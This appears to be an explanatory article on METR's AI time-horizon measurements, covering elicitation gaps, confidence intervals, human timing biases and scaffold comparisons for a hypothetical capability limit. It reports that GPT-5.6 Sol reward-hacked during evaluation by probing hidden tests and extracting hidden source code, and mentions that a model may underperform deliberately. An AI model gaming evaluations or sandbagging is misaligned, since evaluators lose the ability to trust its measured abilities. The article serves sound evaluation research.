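# Measured AI time horizons as lower bounds: elicitation gaps and the case for a safety margin

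## What is a time horizon, and how is it measured?

The time horizon of an AI system measures how hard a task it can complete on its own, judged by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, introduced the measure in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's chart of horizons against release dates became one of the best-known charts of AI progress. The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, credit the chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown, including from the Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio and Senator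 Bernie Sanders.

Strictly speaking, a time horizon belongs to an agent, which is a model together with everything it runs with. The model takes in text and produces text. A program called a scaffold, or harness, prompts the model, gives it tools such as a command line, and runs its loop of actions. The agent also has a token budget, which limits how much text it may read and write in one attempt. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. A configuration is a particular choice of scaffold, prompts, tools, budget and further training. The same model may finish longer tasks in a better configuration. This matters a good deal for certifying that a system is below some level of ability, but fairly little for following the trend over the years.

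### What the number means

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page on which METR publishes its estimates, explains that a time horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a human. People often take an eight-hour time horizon to mean that an AI can work unattended for eight hours, but agents that succeed are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could share them out. By contrast, the work METR has in mind when it calls a task long has to be done in order, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

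The human in the definition is skilled but new to the project, like a freelance contractor. This choice can greatly change the measured horizon. When Kwa and colleagues tried their method on issues from METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers did. The tasks also come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a two-hour horizon on them does not imply that an AI can do other intellectual work that takes a person two hours.

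Nguyen and Fithian make the definition precise. For a fixed population of tasks, p(t) is an agent's average chance of success on the tasks that take humans time t. If p(t) falls steadily as t grows, then p(t) = q at a single task length, called the agent's q-horizon. METR reports it for q = 0.5 and q = 0.8.

Since p(t) is an average, an agent at its 50% horizon could always complete half the tasks of that length and always fail the other half, or it could have even odds on every task. Real agents fall in between. METR's example is an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

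### How METR runs a measurement

METR starts with a suite of tasks for which it knows or has estimated how long humans take. The suite in the 2025 paper had 170 tasks. The shortest take seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data files from one format to another, with only examples to show the rules. An eight-hour task is to rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs thirty times faster on a graphics card. All tasks are scored automatically. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It calls this version Time Horizon 1.1.

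To find out how long a task takes, METR pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to do it as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. Typically about four people attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. One very slow time raises this mean less than it would raise an ordinary average. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks, for instance because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's judgment instead.

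METR first tries a new model on a small development set of tasks, where its staff choose a scaffold and make whatever tweaks they need to stop spurious failures. The candidates include simple research scaffolds, such as ReAct, and commercial coding products, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. This stage is elicitation, the work of bringing out what a model can do. METR then measures the horizon on a separate, larger test set, so that it does not tune the agent on the tasks used for grading.

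The agent attempts each task in the test set six times independently (about eight in the 2025 paper), with a limit on tokens and time for each run. METR then checks for cheating, or reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work as intended. Language models, keyword searches and staff flag suspicious runs, and several reviewers decide which of these to re-score. METR also checks whether the agent had enough tokens, since an agent that runs out partway may fail a task it could have finished. The whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks, including time lost to infrastructure crashes and broken tasks.

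Each run must count as either a success or a failure for the statistical analysis. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues set the pass mark at human performance. On the eight-hour machine-learning tasks, for example, an agent passes if it matches the average score people reached in seven to nine hours.

### From runs to a horizon

METR next fits a curve to the successes and failures. For an agent with a 50% horizon h, the chance of success on a task that takes humans a time t is

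P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

where b is the slope, a positive number that gives how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. This is a logistic regression with the logarithm of human time as its only predictor, and the fit finds the h and b that best match the agent's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half. Each doubling of t lowers the logarithm of the odds of success by b, whether the doubling is from one minute to two or from ten hours to twenty. METR gives less weight to each task that belongs to a large family of related tasks, so that one big family does not dominate the result.

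Setting P equal to another success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate, h × 2^(−ln(q/(1−q))/b). For example, suppose a hypothetical agent has h = 10 hours and b = 0.6. For an 80% success rate, ln(0.8/0.2) is 1.386, and dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31. Halving ten hours 2.31 times gives an 80% horizon of about two hours. The same agent has a 23% chance of completing a 40-hour task.

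A fivefold drop from the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between about 0.54 and 0.69. The invented agent's 99% horizon would be three minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

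The formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time the task takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data for 26 models by fitting a flexible curve instead of a straight line. They found that difficulty was nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes and close to the straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. A limit of many hours would fall where the straight line fits reasonably well, so the flat stretch has little bearing on it.

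### How uncertain is the estimate?

A horizon is estimated from a limited number of tasks and runs, and a different sample of either would have given a somewhat different figure. METR expresses this sampling uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, which it computes with a bootstrap, imitating repeats of the experiment by drawing new samples from the existing data. Kwa and colleagues first draw task families at random with replacement, so some families appear more than once and others not at all. They then draw tasks within those families, and runs within those tasks, in the same way. Fitting the curve to the resulting data set gives one horizon. They repeat this 10,000 times, and the interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the horizons. Drawing whole families matters because six runs at one task carry much less information than single runs at six unrelated tasks.

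METR calculates its intervals as if the human times were known exactly. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, also let those times vary and got intervals 14% wider. All 10,000 of METR's samples come from runs with the same scaffold, tools and budget, so the width of the interval doesn't show how the model would have done with a better set-up.

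The errors are also correlated across models. If the suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks at some length, every model's horizon comes out too high. Kwa and colleagues are therefore more confident in the slope of the trend than in any particular model's horizon, but a certificate has to rely on a particular model's horizon.

As models improved, the intervals widened. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours with an interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours, taken from METR's data file. Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, has an estimate of about 12 hours with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, attributes the wide intervals to a nearly saturated benchmark. When an agent completes most of the suite, there are few failures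 from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to one half. The very long tasks that could produce those failures are scarce.

METR had the same problem with an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which it added in May 2026. It estimated the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. With the new entry, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

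### Where measurement stands after November 2026

In the winter, METR had already described the 228-task suite as nearly saturated and called for longer tasks (*Progress Report*, 2026). On November 20, 2026, it published an update with such tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new suite includes more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones.

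Time horizons have continued to grow exponentially. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon of the best models doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the 207-day doubling time in the 2025 paper. Most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, because paying several professionals to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive, so a horizon of a work week is less certain than one of an hour.

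Models did worse on tasks where no program can check the answer. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations for its researchers, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A horizon of a work week therefore applies only to work with a checkable result, as would a limit that used the same scale.

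### A limit on the horizon

Suppose a rule sets a horizon limit and certifies a system only if its time horizon is below that limit. Because the estimate is uncertain, the rule uses the upper bound of the confidence interval. The rule is hypothetical, as no law or formal proposal appears to use such a limit. With a limit of 24 hours on the 50% horizon, Claude Opus 4.5 would pass, because its upper bound is 10.4 hours. Opus 4.6 would fail because its upper bound is 66 hours, even though its estimate of 12 hours is only half the limit. A suite with more long tasks might reverse that result without any change to the model. If the intervals are well calibrated, a system whose true horizon is exactly at the limit would pass about one time in forty. Using the upper bound protects against bad luck in the draw of tasks and runs, but not against a better scaffold written a month after certification,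 which could push the same model over the limit.

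## In what sense is a measured horizon a lower bound?

A success is stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. If an agent completes an eight-hour task without cheating, the model can do the task, at least in that set-up. If the agent fails, the model may lack the ability, or the set-up may be at fault, for example because the scaffold cut off an error message, the tools were wrong for the job, or the tokens ran out. The model may also have underperformed deliberately. A better configuration could turn some of these failures into successes, which is why people call a measured time horizon a lower bound on what a model can do. The model's true horizon in the tested set-up is exactly a lower bound, but the number METR publishes is only roughly one.

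### The argument

Take a single model, and let h(c) be its true horizon in configuration c. This is the figure METR would get with an unlimited supply of similar tasks and unlimited runs. Let c0 be the configuration that METR tested. Now fix a cost, such as a sum for developing the set-up and a price per attempt, and let H be the highest h(c) among all the configurations affordable at that cost. As long as c0 is one of them,

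H ≥ h(c0)

because the maximum of a set is at least as large as every member. In practical terms, a developer whose new scaffold does worse can always go back to the old one. The ratio G = H / h(c0) is the elicitation gap. It is never less than 1, but only experiments can show how much more than 1 it is.

H depends on the cost ceiling, so any statement of H has to include it. Raising the ceiling adds configurations to the set and removes none, so it can't lower H. With no ceiling, the set would include retraining the model at a cost equal to that of building a new one, and H would no longer describe the system being certified. H can also rise while the model stays the same, because people invent new scaffolds and prices fall. If a certificate is meant to last two years, the relevant H is the one at the end of that period.

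### Why a confidence interval does not cover the gap

METR's confidence interval describes the error around h(c0), the model's horizon in the tested configuration. Suppose a hypothetical model has a true horizon of 10 hours in that configuration and 15 hours in its best one. Suppose also that the estimate is exactly 10 hours, with an interval that extends a factor of two each way, from 5 to 20 hours. This interval contains 15 hours, but its width on a logarithmic scale shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of unrelated task families. Four times as many families would narrow it to about 7.1 to 14.1 hours, which excludes the 15 hours that the model reaches in its best configuration.

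With a limit of 12 hours, this model would fail on the small suite, where its upper bound is 20 hours, and pass on the largest one. The small suite's wide interval happened to leave some margin for better scaffolds, and the largest suite's narrower interval removes that margin.

When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, the upper bound of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. Extra runs on the same tasks narrow the interval much less. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of repeated runs would be all successes or all failures if an agent's runs at a task were independent and its odds of success depended only on the task's length. The actual share is 83%, so a seventh run usually repeats the result of the first six.

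Sampling error can go in either direction and tends to average out over many suites, but the elicitation gap is a one-sided bias that averaging does not remove. A hundred measurements with the same weak scaffold would give a very precise value of h(c0) but would not show how far H is above it.

### Why the published number can be too high

The published number is an estimate of h(c0). It equals h(c0) × B × E, where B is the combined effect of all the biases in measuring h(c0) and E is the sampling error. Since H = h(c0) × G, the published number is a lower bound on H only if B × E is at most G. If the evaluators' elicitation was so good that G is close to 1, sampling error alone would put the number above H about half the time.

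For a certificate, overestimating the horizon is safer than underestimating it, because it makes the limit harder to meet. The error still matters when choosing the size of a margin, since adding a margin to an overestimate could exclude systems that are well below the limit.

Undetected cheating is one such error. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested with its ReAct scaffold. In one task the agent put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such runs. Scoring a detected cheat as a failure can make the horizon too low, because an agent that cheated might have been able to complete the task without cheating.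 METR thinks the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so part of this error comes from elicitation.

A model may also do well because it saw the tasks in training. About 15% of METR's suite is public, including all five tasks from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. In a March 2026 note on its statistical choices, METR recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% horizons moved by no more than 5 to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop came from removing RE-Bench, which includes one problem that Opus 4.6 solved every time and Opus 4.5 never solved.

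Memorization probably isn't the explanation. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized the RE-Bench tasks, and Opus 4.6 seems good at optimization problems in general. But the result shows that a handful of familiar tasks could add nearly five hours to a horizon.

Choosing the best scaffold on the same tasks that determine the score also inflates the measured horizon. Suppose a lab tries ten equally good scaffolds, and each measured horizon has its own random error of about 15%. The highest of the ten measurements will be about 25% too high on average, and the lab could easily mistake this for a gain from elicitation. METR avoids this problem by using a separate development set.

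### Whose hours, and what kind of work?

Human times can be too long as well. The fitted curve depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every human time in the suite were double its correct value, every horizon would be too. The people METR timed did not know the projects, and on METR's own code, contractors who were similarly unfamiliar with it took at least five times as long as the maintainers. Top engineers, such as AI lab staff, would also be faster, according to a note for METR by a main author of the 2025 paper.

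Some of METR's human participants may also have had little reason to hurry. A discussion of the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* considers the case where well-motivated people do about twice as well as those participants on the longest tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon would then be only 35.9 minutes. The post uses a different kind of horizon, based on where two performance curves intersect, so the size of the drop does not apply to METR's figures.

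If the human times are all too long by the same factor, h(c0) and H rise by that factor and the inequality between them still holds. But a limit can mislead if whoever sets it is picturing a different worker from the people who were timed. A lab engineer might read a 24-hour limit as 24 hours of their own work, when someone who knew the project could do the same tasks in about five hours.

Random errors in the human times do not cancel out either. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of researchers' and experts' estimates are within a factor of four. With this much noise, the longest recorded times tend to be overestimates, so a strong model that solves those tasks gets credit for too many hours. METR's rough correction lowers the 50% horizons of the best models by about 30%, though anything from 0 to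 60% is possible. More timed attempts would help, since METR had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Measured horizons also depend on how tidy the tasks are. METR's tasks have clear goals, need little background and come with a program to check the result. Much real work has none of these features, and METR found that performance drops substantially when the scoring is holistic instead of algorithmic. Horizons also vary with the kind of work. According to a note for METR, the same method gave horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks.

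Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark horizons with data on how AI performs on real tasks inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. These ratios are too uncertain to use as corrections, because the benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capabilities rather than measured by METR, and some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Still, a system whose horizon exceeds a limit on tidy tasks may be well below that limit on messy ones.

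### The regularization correction

A mistake in METR's curve fitting also made horizons too long. Until March 3, 2026, the fit included a regularization term that penalized the square of the slope b, which made every curve a little too shallow. Strong models succeed at most of the tasks in the suite, and a shallower curve through those successes reaches 50% at a longer task length. METR reports that removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

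The bootstrap did not reveal this error because it applied the same penalty to every sample. The penalty also generally made models' 80% horizons too short. A certificate based on the 80% horizon would therefore have been dangerously lenient, while one based on a strong model's 50% horizon would have been too strict.

The logistic curve causes a similar problem. It predicts that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do, and those failures make the fitted slope shallower. To measure the effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's record so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The new record was strictly better than the real one, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

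A scaffold that only prevented careless slips on short tasks would improve the agent but could shorten its measured horizon, which complicates the lower-bound argument. METR also tried fitting other reasonable curves, which lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 35% and raised 80% horizons by up to 100%.

The errors can add up. Removing the public tasks and correcting for noisy human times lowers Opus 4.6's 50% horizon on METR's standard curve from 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR does not treat the lower figure as a better estimate, and it is just inside the published confidence interval. But if it were the true horizon in the tested configuration, the published 12 hours would be a lower bound on H only if better elicitation multiplied the true horizon by at least 2.25.

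### Why the number can be too low for other reasons

A measured horizon can also be too low because the test tasks are too short, which is a separate problem from elicitation. As of March 2026, METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it couldn't test agents on longer work. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of 19 software tasks of more than eight hours at least some of the time. Agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler from very precise specifications, projects that would take people weeks or months. Cotra thought agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on this sort of work.

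However, a shortage of long tasks can also make the estimate too high. Where there are few data, the estimate depends on the shape of the curve, and METR's curve tends to overestimate the horizons of the strongest models. Nguyen and Fithian add that difficulty may not rise steadily with length on longer tasks and could flatten out, as it does between 2 and 30 minutes. If it flattens, a small improvement in a model could add many hours to its horizon. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November should ease the shortage.

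METR also leaves failed human attempts out of its task lengths. Suppose four people try a task. Two finish, in 2 hours and 4.5 hours, and the other two give up after six. METR would record the geometric mean of the successful times, which is three hours, even though half the people had not finished after six hours. According to the note for METR, it excludes failures because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. The alternative is survival analysis, a method for data in which some durations are known only to exceed a certain value. It would treat each failure as a completion time of more than six hours, which would increase the task's estimated length.

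In a reanalysis of the human times published on November 29, 2026, ErnestScribbler found that taking failed attempts into account raised horizons by 28 to 47%. If METR was wrong to leave them out, a model with a published horizon of 10 hours has an actual horizon of about 13 to 15 hours, with no change to its scaffold.

In the reanalysis, random uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by only 14%, because errors on different tasks partly cancel. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

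ErnestScribbler could not test whether stronger people had worked on the harder tasks. If they had, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the horizons of the best models would be too low.

METR's correction for noisy human times lowers a horizon by 30%, and its correction for failed attempts raises it by 28 to 47%. Applied together, they leave the horizon between 10% lower and 3% higher. The two corrections come from separate analyses and may not combine this simply, but they give no strong reason to think that errors in the human times bias the published horizon mainly in one direction.

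### Which errors should a margin cover?

An elicitation margin is a factor by which an evaluator multiplies a measured horizon, before comparing it with a limit, to allow for gains from better elicitation. It should cover only errors that a different configuration could remove. If it also corrected for slow human times or a faulty fit, nobody could check its size against evidence of what new scaffolds add, and evaluators would have to revise it whenever METR improved its statistics.

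| Source of error | Effect on the measured 50% horizon | Should an elicitation margin cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffold, prompts, tools, budget or further training short of the best affordable | Too low | Yes |
| Limited number of tasks and runs | Either way | No, the confidence interval does |
| Undetected cheating | Too high | No, review the runs more closely |
| Detected cheating scored as failure | Can be too low | Only where a different prompt would lead to honest attempts |
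| Familiar tasks | Too high | No, use private tasks |
| Best scaffold chosen on the scoring tasks | Too high | No, choose it on separate tasks |
| Human times slow for lack of context or motivation | Too high | No, define the limit by the same kind of worker |
| Noisy times for the longest tasks | Probably too high | No, time more people |
| Tidy tasks | Too high for messy work | No, state which work the limit covers |
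| Regularization before March 2026 | Too high for strong models | No, METR has corrected it |
| Logistic curve | Often too high for strong models | No, report results for several curves |
| Shortage of very long tasks | Often too low, sometimes too high | No, add longer tasks |
| Failed human attempts left out | Too low if the failures reflect difficulty | No, include them in the task lengths |

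## How much do later scaffolds and prompts raise an already tested model's horizon?

Scaffolds and prompts are the easiest parts of a configuration to change, since anyone with access to a model can rewrite them without training anything. In 2024, a few days of work on a scaffold greatly improved METR's results for OpenAI's o1-preview. Comparisons from 2026 mostly found small gains or none, and some well-known scaffolds made agents perform worse.

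### METR's 2024 study

To help evaluators choose a safety margin, METR published experiments in March 2024 that roughly estimated how much modest extra effort could improve a model. METR had already suggested a margin in its example protocol for testing dangerous capabilities, because the developer, or outsiders who had stolen the model, might improve it before the next round of tests.

The test set had 195 tasks in 12 families, chosen to be about as difficult as METR thought would suit the agents of the time. Some were practical, such as copying a simple web game, repairing a server or training an image classifier. But question-answering and reasoning tasks carried 61% of the weight, so the set was quite unlike the software tasks that METR later used to measure time horizons. Agents could use 500,000 tokens per task, at least ten times what METR thought an efficient solution would need,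 and their scores had levelled off by then.

METR wrote four scaffolds of increasing complexity. The basic one had a short prompt and let the model run Bash or Python commands, which it had to write in a fixed text format. The chat version used OpenAI's message format and built-in tool calling. The "all tools" version added file editing, web browsing, image viewing and structured reasoning, along with better prompts and fixes for fragile parts. In the most complex version, the model proposed eight actions at every step, and a reward model chose among them. METR made the reward model by training a copy of the same model on 8,947 human ratings of actions.

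The raw GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained to predict text but not yet to follow instructions, completed 5% of the tasks in the basic scaffold, even with a worked example in its prompt. OpenAI's June 2023 release of GPT-4 completed 30% in the same scaffold, an improvement about as large as that from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4 in the most complex scaffold. METR then raised the June release's score to 38% through its own work on prompts, tools and the reward model.

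The eight-point gain was not statistically significant. But if its confidence interval is roughly symmetric and extends down to zero, it also extends up to about 16 points, so the data are as compatible with twice the gain as with no gain. How much a gain in points multiplies the horizon depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

METR said its figures might be too high, partly because it had picked tasks on which agents like these were likely to differ. It had also kept some task families only if an agent running GPT-4 Turbo had solved at least one of the tasks it tried. A suite with more evenly spread difficulty would probably show smaller differences. Staff had also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw GPT-4, so the 5% figure may understate what it could do.

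The figures might also be too low. OpenAI had probably optimized GPT-4 less for dangerous tasks than for ordinary ones, which would leave more room for easy improvements. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public interface, and full access to the weights might have produced much better results. METR also left out some obvious techniques, such as training the model on human demonstrations.

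The gain from 30% to 38% matters more for certification than the gain from 5% to 30%, because a regulator would normally test a finished product that already follows instructions. The larger gain is a reason not to test a model before its developer has finished training it.

### Four days with o1-preview

In September 2024, METR tested o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering. At first it performed far below GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. After four days of changes to the scaffold, but not to the model's weights, it was level with the best public model. A certificate based on the first result would have ranked o1-preview below GPT-4o, which it could match or beat with the improved scaffold.

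This result is a change in rank and doesn't directly give a multiplier for a safety margin, because METR did not introduce the time horizon until the following March. The initial ranking was suspicious because the scaffold is a likely cause when a developer's new flagship does much worse than its predecessor. If the same fault had held the model back by only a third, an evaluator would have had no such clue, because the result would have looked like ordinary progress.

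### Do commercial scaffolds beat METR's?

Anthropic and OpenAI have put a great deal of work into Claude Code and Codex, so METR's plainer scaffolds might understate what the companies' models can do. In February 2026, METR published a comparison on its enlarged task suite. It already had horizons for Claude Opus 4.5 in the ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in the Triframe scaffold, and it added measurements of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex.

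ReAct is a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. Codex is similar but has a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code also has one main loop, but the model can start subagents (other instances of itself) to search through code or plan the next steps. In Triframe, before every action, one subagent advises on strategy, several propose actions in parallel, and several more compare the proposals. The scaffold then carries out only the highest-rated one.

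The commercial scaffolds have much more elaborate prompts than ReAct and Triframe, including instructions to keep a to-do list on long tasks. The companies also optimized these scaffolds for their own models, whereas METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any company's models.

Each model had the same token budget in both scaffolds, 8 million for Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. METR modified Claude Code and Codex slightly to show the agent how many tokens it had left and to retry requests that timed out. It then looked for tasks on which Claude Code and Codex had done far worse than its own scaffolds and read the transcripts. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR re-scored those runs. Any bias from this search probably favored Claude Code and Codex, because the search started from their worst results.

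Claude Code had a longer horizon than ReAct in 50.7% of METR's bootstrap samples, or about as often as not. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe was probably the better scaffold for GPT-5, although the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier tests of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4, and of Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, had not shown major improvements either.

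These percentages show which scaffold is more likely to be ahead, but not by how much. One would expect a result near 50% if Claude Code and ReAct were equally good, but it could also occur if Claude Code were 10% better and the sampled tasks and runs happened to favor ReAct.

The transcripts suggest that the commercial scaffolds had no clear advantage because nobody checks in on the model during a horizon measurement, as people usually do when they use Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run with a short report to a nonexistent user, offering, for example, to commit its changes. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once made a four-step plan, realized at the fourth step that its solution was not very good, and submitted it anyway. In a task that limited the number of queries to a function, it used up most of them with an automated script that never printed the answers.

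The comparison may still underrate the commercial scaffolds. They might need more tokens, although quadrupling Claude Code's budget to 32 million barely changed its horizon. OpenAI's version of GPT-5 made for Codex might also use that scaffold better. The researcher who ran the comparison doubts that it would more than double the horizon, and expects moderate gains from small changes such as a prompt that discourages giving up early. A gain well short of a doubling could still be decisive for a certificate, since a 60% improvement would bring a system with a 15-hour horizon to a 24-hour limit.

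The choice between METR's own scaffolds seems to matter too. In preliminary measurements, Opus 4.5 did better in ReAct than in Triframe, while the reverse was true for GPT-5. The commercial scaffolds were therefore compared with whichever METR scaffold suited the model better. Running both models in the same scaffold would probably have left an elicitation gap for one of them.

### What changed in the January 2026 re-estimates?

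METR's move to Time Horizon 1.1 gives some further evidence about already tested models. In January 2026, METR switched from Vivaria, evaluation software it had built in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The switch changed the scaffolding and prompts. METR also added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53.

When METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of a November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. GPT-5's rise would strongly support a large safety margin if better scaffolding had caused all of it. To separate the effect of scaffolding from other changes, METR ran several models on the same tasks in both Vivaria and Inspect. The table gives their 50% horizons in minutes.

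| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

For Opus 4.5, the switch to Inspect lowered the horizon by 7% on the old tasks, and the new tasks then raised it by 19%, which together give the published increase of 11%. The horizon of OpenAI's o3 fell by 17% from the switch on the old tasks but rose by 3% on the new ones. METR concluded that the changed tasks and random noise explain most of the movement, and the infrastructure a relatively small share. GPT-5 was not in either comparison, so its 55% increase can't be split this way, but the other models' results suggest that better scaffolding was not the main cause.

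The scaffold did have some effect, as GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in Vivaria when METR compared success rates task by task. GPT-4o's horizon on the old tasks fell by 35%, from 9.2 to 6 minutes. That fall lies within the flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found, where a small loss of ability can shorten the horizon by a large percentage.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon instead rose from 122 to 164 minutes on the same tasks, but METR reported no significant difference in its task scores. A rise of a third after a change of scaffold may therefore be noise.

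### Gains on coding benchmarks

Researchers can also use coding benchmarks to compare scaffolds on the same model. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Golev, 2026) tested Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three open-source scaffolds: Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. The agents attempted 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a command-line benchmark. For a given model, success rates differed between scaffolds by 0 to 8 percentage points, and only the largest difference was statistically significant.

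The scaffolds differed much more in efficiency, with some using up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as others. Efficiency matters because the elicitation gap compares configurations at a stated cost. If a cheap scaffold does as well as an expensive one on short tasks, the money saved can pay for longer attempts at harder tasks.

Golev also found that each scaffold tended to fail in its own way, whichever model it ran. OpenCode tended to get stuck in idle loops until time ran out, while OpenHands-SDK had trouble with checking work and with its turn limit. A new scaffold without these faults might do better than all three, so the small differences between existing scaffolds don't limit how much a better design could add.

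Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* covers more scaffolds. Runta used its own platform to test Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, in 12 configurations of nine scaffolds, with 30 trials per configuration. Codex had the highest pass rate, at 66.7% (20 trials), and OpenCode and Hermes had the lowest, at 50% (15 trials). Luck alone could easily produce a spread of that size among 12 equally good configurations.

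Kimi Code, Moonshot's own scaffold, passed 56.7% of the trials, slightly below the average and behind both Codex and Claude Code, which OpenAI and Anthropic built for their own models. As in METR's comparison, the developer's scaffold was not clearly the best for its model. Higher cost did not mean better results either. The median cost per task was $18.34 in Claude Code and $3.47 in Codex, but Codex solved one more task.

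### Work other than coding

Agents did worse at running a company with Claude Code or Codex than with a minimal scaffold. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) gives each agent a software business with $1 million in cash to run for 500 simulated days. The agent sets prices, buys advertising, funds research and negotiates with customers through a Python interface, and its score is the cash left at the end.

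Most of the results come from a scaffold that provides little more than a command line and tools for reading and editing files. At the start of each simulated week, it clears the record of the agent's actions and keeps only the instructions and a memory file that the agent can edit. Chen and colleagues chose this design after finding that the open-source scaffolds OpenCode and Pi could not reliably manage the model's context over 500 days.

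Chen and colleagues then ran Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex. Both agents took far fewer turns per simulated day and got worse results. The researchers could not see everything inside the commercial scaffolds, but they suspect that prompts oriented toward software engineering caused the difference.

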